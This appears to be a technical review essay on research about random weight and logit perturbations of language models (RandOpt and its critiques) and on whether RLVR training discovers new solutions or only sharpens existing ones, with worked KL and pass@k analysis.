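Gan and Isola used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They made 1,000 copies of each, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight, and plotted the copies on a flat map, coloured by how much their accuracy had changed. The small models seemed to sit on peaks, with worse copies all around them, and the larger models in valleys, with many better copies nearby.

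They summarised the maps by the solution density, the probability that a noisy copy beats the original's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P( s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m )

Here s is the score on a task, θ is the original weights and ε is the noise. The density rose steadily with model size at several margins. Among 500 noisy copies of each model, the share that at least matched the original's accuracy rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

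A share of about half is unremarkable at a margin of zero, because if noise fixes as many answers as it spoils on average, about half of the copies will beat the original by luck. It is more striking that no copy of the smallest model matches the original on GSM8K, and that some copies of the largest models gain several points.

However, the same noise scale can produce different KL in different models. The noise moved the largest model about eight times as far in weight distance as the smallest, and the resulting KL also depends on each model's Fisher information matrix. In the evolution strategies (ES) experiments of Hoy and colleagues, which used a noise scale of 0.0015, the noisy copies were probably within 0.25 nats of the original model. If Qwen2.5 responds similarly and the quadratic rule holds, a scale of 0.005 would produce up to about 2.8 nats, enough for accuracy to collapse.

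Part of the trend could therefore come from larger models moving less in KL. Suppose that, for every model size, the change in accuracy is normally distributed with a mean of −0.3 × KL and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √KL. Only 0.1% of copies would at least match the original at 1 nat, but 38% would at 0.01 nats. This can't be the whole explanation, because that share would never exceed half. The share gaining at least 5 points would also rise from 0.02% at 1 nat to 0.6% at 0.1 nats, then fall to practically zero at 0.01 nats.

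Gan and Isola also argue that the better copies are specialists. They ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks, averaged the correlations between the rankings, and subtracted the average from 1. The result, which rose with model size, is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. But noise in measuring equally good copies would also make the rankings unrelated. In a small model, some copies may diverge more than others and get worse at everything, which would make the rankings agree. Only a value above 1 would mean that gains on one task tend to come with losses on others.

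### Random search and a vote

If good copies are common, one can find them by guessing. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Make 5,000 noisy copies of the model, with a noise scale of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Answer each test question with the most common answer among the 50.

They compared this with PPO, GRPO and ES at equal training compute. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the accuracies in percent were:

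| | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 82.9 | 60.6 | 27.2 |
| PPO | 69.0 | 88.4 | 63.1 | 40.2 |
| GRPO | 68.5 | 87.0 | 63.5 | 51.0 |
| ES | 71.0 | 87.2 | 69.9 | 45.2 |
| RandOpt | 85.0 | 89.5 | 73.7 | 43.0 |

RandOpt did best on three of these four tasks, but it combined the votes of 50 models, while PPO, GRPO and ES each gave a single answer. When Gan and Isola also had the trained models vote over 50 samples, all three reached about 79% on Countdown. The GRPO baseline may also have been weak. It left Llama-3.1-8B at 10.0% on Countdown, slightly below where it started, whereas Hoy and colleagues got a smaller Llama model to 37.8%.

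Some of RandOpt's gain came from better formatting. It raised Qwen2.5-3B to 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

### Noise without touching the weights

Dufour and colleagues ran the released code on OLMo and, on five of the seven tasks, found larger gains than Gan and Isola had reported, so both sides agree that the effect is real.

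They then perturbed less and less of the model. On Countdown, adding noise to all the weights raised OLMo's score from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to just one decoder block (one of the stacked layers that form the network) recovered much of that gain. Even noise in a single component of the first block recovered at least 85% of the gain.

Finally, Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and altered the model's logits, the scores it computes for every token in its vocabulary at each step and converts into probabilities. For each candidate, they drew one random number per vocabulary token and added these same numbers to the logits at every step of every answer. A candidate might, for example, be slightly more likely than the original model to choose "so" over "therefore" wherever either could come next. They selected candidates and took votes as before.

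With 1,000 candidates, this raised OLMo's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, against 74.7% for noise in all the weights. The gap overstates the advantage of logit noise, because weight noise reached 80.7% with 5,000 candidates. A separate comparison gave both methods 5,000 candidates and used Gan and Isola's prompts, data and scoring:

| Model and task | Original | Weight noise | Logit noise | Vote over ordinary samples |
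|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B, USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |

(The original model scores lower on MATH-500 here because this protocol cuts answers off at 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048.)

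Weight noise and logit noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was significantly better on three and significantly worse on three.

Three of the 22 ties, all on USPTO, are uninformative because both methods scored exactly what they would have by always naming the most common class. A tie also doesn't rule out a real difference. For the smallest Qwen model on MATH-500, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 points worse to 4.0 points better. The evidence that the methods are about equally good is strongest for OLMo on Countdown and GSM8K, where the intervals stay within about a point of zero.

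### Diversity, selection and voting

A vote can raise accuracy even if no single model is an expert. Suppose noisy copies of a model answer a question correctly 40% of the time and give each of 12 wrong answers 5% of the time. The most common answer among 50 copies will almost certainly be correct.

Ordinary sampling can supply the same diversity. Dufour and colleagues took 50 samples from the unmodified OLMo model at a temperature of 0.7, and the majority vote scored 92.0% on Countdown, as good as with either kind of noise. Gan and Isola had reported 66.8% for majority voting with this model and task. The prompts and scoring were the same, so different sampling settings may explain the gap. If the higher figure is right, nearby experts are not needed to explain the results on this task.

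Selection matters more when the model is weak. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, plain voting reached 24.9%, well below both methods that selected candidates first. Selection can help because each candidate's noise stays fixed across questions, so noise that helps on the 200 training examples may also help on new ones. Dufour and colleagues prove that selection has no effect under ordinary sampling, which draws fresh randomness for every answer, because a sample's past score carries no information about its next answer.

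The selected copies were hardly experts individually. In OLMo's Countdown run, the best copy gained 11 points on the selection examples but only 2.4 on new questions. Picking the luckiest copy could account for most of that gap. If 5,000 equally good copies had scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would beat the average by about 11. In a further check on 200 new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen noisy copies 69.4%, and the original model 67.7%.

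Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, ran a smaller version of the search on GSM8K with 18 models, keeping the best 20 of 300 copies. On average, only 20% of the kept copies still beat the original model on new questions, and for six of the models none did.

### Weight noise as a shift in the logits

Dufour and colleagues also offer a reason why the two kinds of noise might act alike. For small noise, the logits ℓ change roughly linearly with the weights:

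ℓ(θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + σJε

Here σ is the noise scale, ε is standard Gaussian noise, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. To test the formula, they ran OLMo on fixed text and found the positions where weight noise changed the most likely token. They then counted how often the formula predicted the same new token:

| Noise scale | Same new token |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
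| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The formula works well at 0.001, the scale Gan and Isola used in most of their experiments. But they drew their landscapes at 0.005, where the formula would probably miss more than half of the changes. So the analysis applies better to the random search than to the landscapes.

Even where the formula holds, weight noise isn't equivalent to a fixed shift in the logits. J depends on the text so far, so the same weight noise can make a token more likely in one context and less likely in another. Experiments show that the two kinds of noise perform about equally well, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

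Another experiment also suggests that weight noise and logit noise work in much the same way. If weight noise supplied useful variation that logit noise lacks, using both should work better than using either alone. In nine of 12 model-task pairs, using both did no better than using the more effective one alone.

### What may still be special about the weights

Dufour and colleagues conclude that useful structure near pretrained weights isn't needed to explain the gains, but they don't rule it out. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest solution densities in larger models. Dufour and colleagues also mainly compare ensembles, whereas solution density concerns single models.

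One result about single models supports the weight-space view. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, combined the noise from many scored copies into one set of weights, giving more influence to copies that scored well. The resulting models scored 8.1 points higher than the originals on average, across five models and five tasks. They beat RandOpt's single-model version by 6.5 points with a tenth as many candidates.

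Voting can't explain this gain, because each combined model answers alone. Simple averaging doesn't seem to be enough to produce it, since an average of selected copies in Dufour and colleagues' tests gained 1.8 points on Countdown but lost 1.3 on MATH-500. A useful control would combine logit noise from high-scoring candidates in the same way.

Gröger and colleagues suggest why very different perturbations might help. They froze 18 models and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the model's internal activations on every input. This raised average accuracy over 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a LoRA adapter did. If adding constant vectors is enough to adapt a model to a task, random weight noise may sometimes produce a similar shift by chance, and a fixed shift in the logits might have part of the same effect. But later layers can turn a constant shift into different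 effects on different inputs, so the result doesn't show that adaptation is just a preference for certain tokens.

As of December 2026, Gan and Isola do not appear to have published a reply, although Dufour and colleagues thank Isola for feedback. The *Neural Thickets* project site has since added an extension of the method, MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, which repeatedly searches, takes a vote and trains a single model on the result. It reached 92.9% on GSM8K with OLMo-3-7B.

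### The same comparison at equal KL

Neither *Neural Thickets* nor the response to it reports the KL between the noisy models and the original. *Neural Thickets* uses KL only as a penalty in its PPO and GRPO baselines. The matched comparison used the same number of candidates for both kinds of noise, but the two kinds may have changed the model's outputs by very different amounts.

For logit noise, the KL is easy to approximate. Adding b_v to the logit of token v multiplies its probability by e^(b_v) before rescaling. At a given prefix, the forward KL from the original is about half the variance of b under the original probabilities p. Averaged over random draws with standard deviation σ, this gives

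expected KL ≈ ½ σ² ( 1 − Σ_v p_v² )

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, logit noise with a σ of 0.5 causes a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, it causes only 0.00025 nats. Moderate logit noise therefore mostly affects choices the model was already unsure about, whereas weight noise may also affect confident ones.

A matched-KL version of the test would rescale a few hundred weight perturbations and a few hundred sets of logit noise to the same forward KL from the original model, such as 0.1 nats. Both studies always chose the most likely token, so this test would need to sample at temperature 1 instead. It would compare the spread of rewards for the two kinds of noise before any selection, then compare ensembles, and repeat both comparisons at several model sizes.

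If both kinds of noise produced the same share of models that gain 5 points at a KL of 0.1 nats, the weights near the original would show no special concentration of experts. If weight noise produced a larger share, that would be evidence of such a concentration. If solution density still rose with model size at equal KL, Gan and Isola's trend could not be a by-product of larger models moving less in KL.

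Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, ran a related test with two kinds of weight noise, one equally strong on every weight and the other scaled to suit each part of the network. For a Llama, a Gemma and an OLMo model, they set the strength of the scaled noise to match the first kind in KL and in its effect on internal activations.

Scaled noise had 3.7 points higher ensemble accuracy with Llama on Countdown, but the other five differences were under one point. The matching was rough because they measured KL only for the first token after the prompt and tried strengths a factor of two apart, or roughly a factor of four in KL. They also didn't include logit noise in the comparison.

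### Peaks around small models

Gan and Isola's results complicate Adewuyi's reading of RLVR landscapes. Adewuyi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with RLVR. Even before such training, none of Gan and Isola's 500 noisy copies of that model matched its accuracy on GSM8K. A peak at the centre of its landscape after RLVR may therefore be partly due to the model's size. If a 32-billion-parameter model ended the same training in a valley, the valley might have been there from the start, so it would not by itself show that training had explored more.

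Size alone can't explain the timing, because a peak caused only by size should be visible at step 0, whereas Adewuyi's correlation between KL and reward became strongly negative in the first few steps. However, a low starting reward could have hidden the peak at step 0. Gan and Isola's Countdown map has a similar problem. Their smallest model solved only 0.1% of the questions, so whether a noisy copy matched it depended on a handful of questions at most.

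The studies also differ in task and in noise. GSM8K answers are right or wrong, while Adewuyi's name-sorting task gives partial credit. Adewuyi scaled the noise to each tensor, up to 5% of its norm along each axis. At the edge of that grid, a typical weight of 0.02 would change by about 0.001, a fifth as much as in Gan and Isola's maps, which would cause about 1/25 as much KL under the quadratic rule. But a scaling factor of 1 in a normalisation layer would change by about 0.05, ten times as much as in Gan and Isola's maps. Because of these differences, the same model could appear to be on a peak in one study and on a plateau in the other.

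To separate the effect of model size from the effect of training, one could map the reward landscapes of a small and a large model before and after the same RLVR run, using the same task and noise that causes the same KL in both models. If the small model already has a peak before training on the prompts it can answer, RLVR did not create that peak.

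## What would count as evidence of exploration

Researchers use "exploration" to mean at least three things. It can mean varied sampling, in which a model's rollouts for one prompt differ enough for some to succeed where others fail. It can mean novelty, in which the trained policy produces solutions that the starting policy would rarely or never have written. It can also mean searching weight space by trying many sets of weights, as evolution strategies do. Any of these can occur without the others, since rollouts can vary widely without containing anything new, and models with different weights can give the same answers. The dispute over whether RLVR explores or sharpens is mainly about novelty.

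### What KL divergence misses

KL divergence measures none of the three. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 80% of the time and by another 20% of the time. Its reverse KL from this starting policy is 0.223 nats if training makes it use each method half the time, which makes its samples more varied, and also if training makes it always use the first method, which makes them less varied. KL also doesn't measure search through weight space. In experiments by Hoy and colleagues, evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO but caused about half as much KL.

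When it comes to novelty, KL can rank two training runs the wrong way round. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, filtering out its wrong answers takes a reverse KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and adds no new completions. Now suppose another model learns a method to which the starting policy gave a probability of one in a billion, and uses it half the time. The reverse KL on that problem is at least

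0.5 ln(0.5 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.5 ln 0.5 = 9.7 nats

If this happens on 1% of prompts and nothing else changes, the average KL is only 0.097 nats. A model that went from 10% to 100% on every prompt would have an average KL 24 times as large without having found anything new.

Forward KL, which Adewuyi used for the landscapes, is even less sensitive to the discovery. Completions sampled from the starting policy almost never use the new method, so forward KL reflects only that the old completions have become half as likely. On that prompt it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and it would be the same if the model wrote gibberish half the time instead of using the new method.

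Training is very unlikely to find a method by luck if each rollout has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it. At 1,024 rollouts per step, it would take about a million steps to sample the method once. But suppose the method requires nine unusual choices, each with a probability of 10%. If practice on easier problems raises each probability to 93%, the method's probability rises from one in a billion to about a half.

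This possibility makes evidence from individual tokens harder to interpret. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two RLVR-trained versions of it. On the trained models' own solutions, the next-token distributions were nearly unchanged at over 98% of positions for one version and over 83% for the other. Where they changed, training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible. Replacing fewer than 40 of the starting model's tokens per response with tokens from the less altered version raised the starting model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to about 25%.

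These findings fit sharpening, but they don't rule out novelty. A combination of forty choices, each of which the starting model makes half the time, has a probability of about one in a trillion, although many other combinations might lead to the same solution.

### The nearest perfect policy

A proof by Shenfeld and colleagues shows why the filtered model, which keeps only the starting policy's correct completions, is the nearest fully correct policy in KL. Let p be the starting policy, s its probability of success on a prompt, and q any policy that always succeeds. Every completion that q writes is correct, and the filtered model gives each of these a probability of p(y)/s. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

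KL(q || p) = ln(1/s) + KL(q || filtered model)

The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if q is the filtered model.

If s is 10% and a perfect policy is 4 nats from the starting policy, the equation puts it 1.7 nats from the filtered model. Those 1.7 nats mean the policy must have changed the mix of correct completions, but they don't show whether it added new ones or dropped most of the old ones.

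Shenfeld and colleagues go on to prove that training converges to the nearest perfect policy that the model can represent. Their proof treats each round of training as two steps. Training filters the current policy for correct completions, then fits the model to the result. The theorem assumes the following:

- The set of possible completions is finite, and rewards are 0 or 1.
- The available policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the adjustable parameters apart from a normalising term.
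- Every available policy gives every completion some probability.
- At least one available policy always succeeds.
- The fitting step is exact, or its errors have a finite total.

Taken literally, the third and fourth assumptions conflict unless every completion is correct, so the result makes sense only as a statement about a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family, so convergence may not be exact.

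The assumption about fitting errors matters too. A policy with one adjustable score for each of three outcomes might solve a problem by a common method 8% of the time, by a rare method 2% of the time, and fail otherwise. Ordinary gradient ascent raises each correct outcome's score in proportion to its current probability, so the common method gains faster. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the common method's share of correct answers has risen from 80% to about 99%, whereas the filtered model would have kept it at 80%. Nearly losing the rare method adds only 0.18 nats to the KL divergence, on top of the 2.22 nats that 99% accuracy requires.

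Low KL after training is consistent with sharpening but doesn't prove it, because the policy may also have lost some of its solutions or discovered new ones on a small share of prompts.

### Which problems each model can solve

A more direct test is to sample many answers from both models and compare their pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled completions is correct. For a problem with pass rate s, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − s)^k. Suppose the starting model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, while the trained model solves them 95% and 0% of the time. The trained model has a higher average pass@1 (47.5% versus 25.5%) but a lower average pass@256 (50% versus 96%).

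*The Invisible Leash* reports this kind of reversal. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL, an RLVR-trained version of it, solved 83.3%. With 30 problems, that is a difference of three. The researchers repeated the comparison with other models and on other tasks, including science questions, code and logic puzzles, using at least 1,024 attempts per problem:

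| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the starting model | Only by the trained model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 | 437 |

Each model lost more problems than it gained. Some of the differences must be luck, because a problem with a pass rate of one in 10,000 has only a 56% chance of being solved at least once in 8,192 attempts. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains are far too uneven to be luck alone, while Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains could easily be.

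The study describes these figures as counts of correct completions, but each row adds up to the number of problems in the benchmarks, so the figures appear to count problems. If a trained model finds a new method for a problem the starting model could already solve, the table shows no change. The table is therefore good evidence that RLVR seldom enables a model to solve new problems, but weaker evidence about whether the model learns new methods.

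Some gains may not reflect new ability. On two of the tasks where ProRL's gains were clearest, the starting model was already partly competent but often failed to use the answer format that the checker required.

Longer training increased the net loss of solved problems in one run. The researchers used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, and tracked a set of olympiad problems with 256 attempts each. After 30 steps the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61.

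They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems with DAPO and with supervised fine-tuning. Across six maths benchmarks, the fine-tuned model gained 101 problems and lost 50, while the DAPO model gained 48 and lost 112. Fine-tuning has an advantage here because its example solutions can come from outside the model. The two models also differed in reward. On MATH-500, for example, the DAPO model reached 85.0% on a single attempt and the fine-tuned model reached 78.2%. Some of the DAPO model's losses may result from that extra sharpening.

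*The Invisible Leash* also offers a proof that RLVR cannot make a practically undetectable solution detectable. In the proof, a completion's probability can grow by at most a factor of e^(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T the number of tokens and K the number of updates, and any finite factor is treated as negligible. But if ηK is 0.001 and the completion has 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 500 million, enough to raise one in a billion to nearly a half. The proof also treats each prompt separately, whereas in a real network, training on one problem changes the answers to others.

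### Why policies narrow

A loss of variety, often called diversity collapse, doesn't necessarily mean that training failed to explore. The objective may favour a narrow policy even if the run sampled many kinds of solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, an objective that a KL penalty counteracts but doesn't replace. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so rare successes receive a larger reward than common ones.

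In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues found that a weak KL penalty in either direction can itself favour a narrow policy. A better optimiser would then only reach that policy more reliably. They rescaled the rewards so that the optimum gives substantial probability to every kind of high-reward solution, which improved diversity with either direction of KL in models of language and of chemical structures.

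Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report that the kind of divergence does make a difference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write database queries for a benchmark called BIRD, and also tested it on Spider, another set of database questions. One version used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each policy from an equal mixture of the two. The scores are percentages:

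| Training | BIRD, most likely answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL penalty | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon penalty | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

On BIRD, forward and reverse KL did about equally well at 16 attempts. Forward KL did better on Spider, but the direction of the KL was not the only difference. The forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon versions also applied their penalty only to prompts that the starting model had solved in at least six of eight attempts, and they rehearsed that model's correct answers to those prompts.

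When Li and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon penalty to all prompts, pass@16 on BIRD rose to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model's, but accuracy on the most likely answer fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO's. For the versions in the table, pass@16 stayed below the starting model's, so the penalties seem to have preserved old solutions more than they helped find new ones.

Entropy can be misleading as well. *The Invisible Leash* found that ProRL had a higher average token entropy than its starting model (0.52 against 0.44), while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. This fall doesn't necessarily mean that ProRL varies its wording but uses fewer methods, because a maths problem usually has one correct answer. If a model always solves such a problem, the entropy of its final answers is zero, even if it uses ten different methods.

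### Training that aims to explore

The long-trained ProRL models provide evidence for both sides. Their developers used a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference policy, so the policy could keep moving away from where it started. The developers argue that RLVR can substantially extend a model's reasoning in areas where its earlier training was weak. *The Invisible Leash* found gains on a few puzzles that require a model to combine simple operations, as in the nine-choice example, but losses outnumbered gains overall.

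Changing the reward has produced more encouraging results. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, gave each rollout a bonus for differing from the others in its group. They represented a completion by h, the average of the model's internal activations over its tokens, and added to its reward

bonus = β h′Σ⁻¹h

Here β sets the size of the bonus, and Σ is a matrix that records which directions the group's activations already cover. A completion with unusual activations gets a larger bonus.

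With this bonus, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@k kept up with its starting model's at every k tested, including the large values where it had fallen behind without the bonus. On AIME 2024, it did as well in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256. Its answers were also much less probable under the starting model. Nonsense is improbable too, so this alone would prove little, but together with the pass@k results it is some evidence of useful novelty.

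Another way to vary the rollouts is to add noise to the model's weights. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise to a copy of the model before each batch, generated rollouts with the noisy copy, and used the rewards to update the original weights. This makes the variation consistent within each rollout, as with Plappert and colleagues' Atari agents. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average pass@256 on five maths benchmarks was 74.7% with GRPO, 77.1% with fixed noise, and 79.5% when they adjusted the noise to the model's confidence and the similarity of its answers.

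They also tried adjusting the noise to hold its KL at a target, but this reached only 75.1%. They attribute this to delay, since the KL measured on one batch set the noise for the next. They avoided KL in the version that worked best because estimates from two samples are very noisy.

These comparisons are with GRPO, so a higher pass@256 could mean that noise helped the model keep old solutions rather than find new ones. In a 4-billion-parameter model, noise lowered pass@1 from 33.8% to 31.9% and raised pass@256 from 72.0% to 72.5%. A model that had trained less might show the same pattern.

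More directly, Bai and colleagues looked for AIME problems that the starting model failed in all 300 attempts but the noise-trained model solved at least once. With help from Google's Gemini, they judged that the successful solutions typically took approaches absent from the starting model's attempts. This is the right kind of comparison, but 300 failures show only that the pass rate is probably below 1%. A model with a 0.5% pass rate has a 22% chance of failing all 300 attempts, and a 27% chance of producing at least one success for GRPO to reinforce in a group of 64 rollouts. Running the same search on a GRPO-trained model would show how often ordinary sharpening produces such cases.

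Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, measured exploration during training. They argue that pass@k can mislead because a run may explore successfully and then trade variety for a higher pass@1. They therefore paired each method's rollouts with GRPO's and counted the prompts that the method "rescued" by finding at least one correct answer where GRPO found none, then subtracted the prompts where the reverse was true.

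The paper's most successful method learns how much noise to add to each weight and divides a prompt's 16 rollouts among four noisy models. It rescued more prompts than it lost throughout training. Average pass@1 rose from 43.0% to 44.0% for an OLMo model and from 45.4% to 46.9% for a Qwen model. Fixed noise of the same overall size did worse than GRPO, which suggests that how the noise is spread across the weights matters.

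However, rescuing a prompt doesn't necessarily mean discovering a new solution. A policy with a pass rate of 5% fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, so GRPO may have been able to solve many of the rescued prompts with more samples. Later in training, a method may also rescue prompts because it has already learned more. The number of rescued prompts is good evidence of more useful sampling, but it doesn't show how probable the successful solutions were under the starting policy.

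### A test that combines measures

A better test would start two training runs from the same policy, one with ordinary GRPO and one with a method meant to encourage exploration. It would then compare a checkpoint from each run on problems that neither run trained on. The two checkpoints should have the same reward and the same reverse KL from the starting policy. Otherwise the less-trained model has an advantage at large k, because a policy that has barely moved keeps nearly all the solutions it began with.

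The first measurement is pass@k for the starting policy and both trained ones, with k in the thousands.

The next quantity to measure is the starting policy's probability of each new success. This is the total probability of solving the problem, or of using a particular method, rather than the probability of one exact completion. If all k samples from the starting policy fail, its pass rate is below about 3/k with 95% confidence. Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million samples, which is practical only for the few problems selected by a first round of sampling.

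Log-ratios can rule out some candidates more cheaply. Let a be the trained policy's pass rate on a problem, and let L be the average of ln(trained/start) over its correct completions. Since the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average,

starting policy's pass rate ≥ a × e^(−L)

Suppose a trained policy's success rate on a problem, a, is 0.8, and L, the average of log(trained probability / starting probability) over its correct solutions, is 4 nats. The starting policy must then have solved the problem at least about 1.5% of the time, so the success was not new. A large L doesn't show that the success was new, because a model that always writes the same solution word for word could have an L of 100 nats on a problem that the starting policy often solved in other words.

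The last measurement is the variety of methods among correct solutions. People or another model could group the solutions by method, using the same number of correct solutions from each policy because a larger sample will usually contain more methods.

For each trained policy, the main possible results are:

| Pass@k compared with the start | Starting policy's probability of the new successes | Methods | What it would show |
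|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | No new successes | Same mix | Sharpening |
| Lower | Few or no new successes | Fewer | Sharpening that lost solutions |
| Higher | Low, but high enough for training to have sampled them | Mostly old | Sharpening of rare solutions |
| Higher | Too low for training to have sampled them by luck | Some new | Discovery of new solutions |
| About the same | Same, but the new methods were too improbable to sample by luck | Some new | New methods for problems already within reach |

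If the run meant to explore has a higher pass@k than the GRPO run but no new successes, it has preserved more of the starting policy's solutions. If its advantage disappears when the two runs are compared at equal KL and reward, the advantage probably came from training less. A claim of discovery would be strongest if the same kinds of new solution appeared in several runs with different seeds. On a benchmark like AIME, with 30 problems, two or three lucky successes can change pass@k by up to 10 percentage points.
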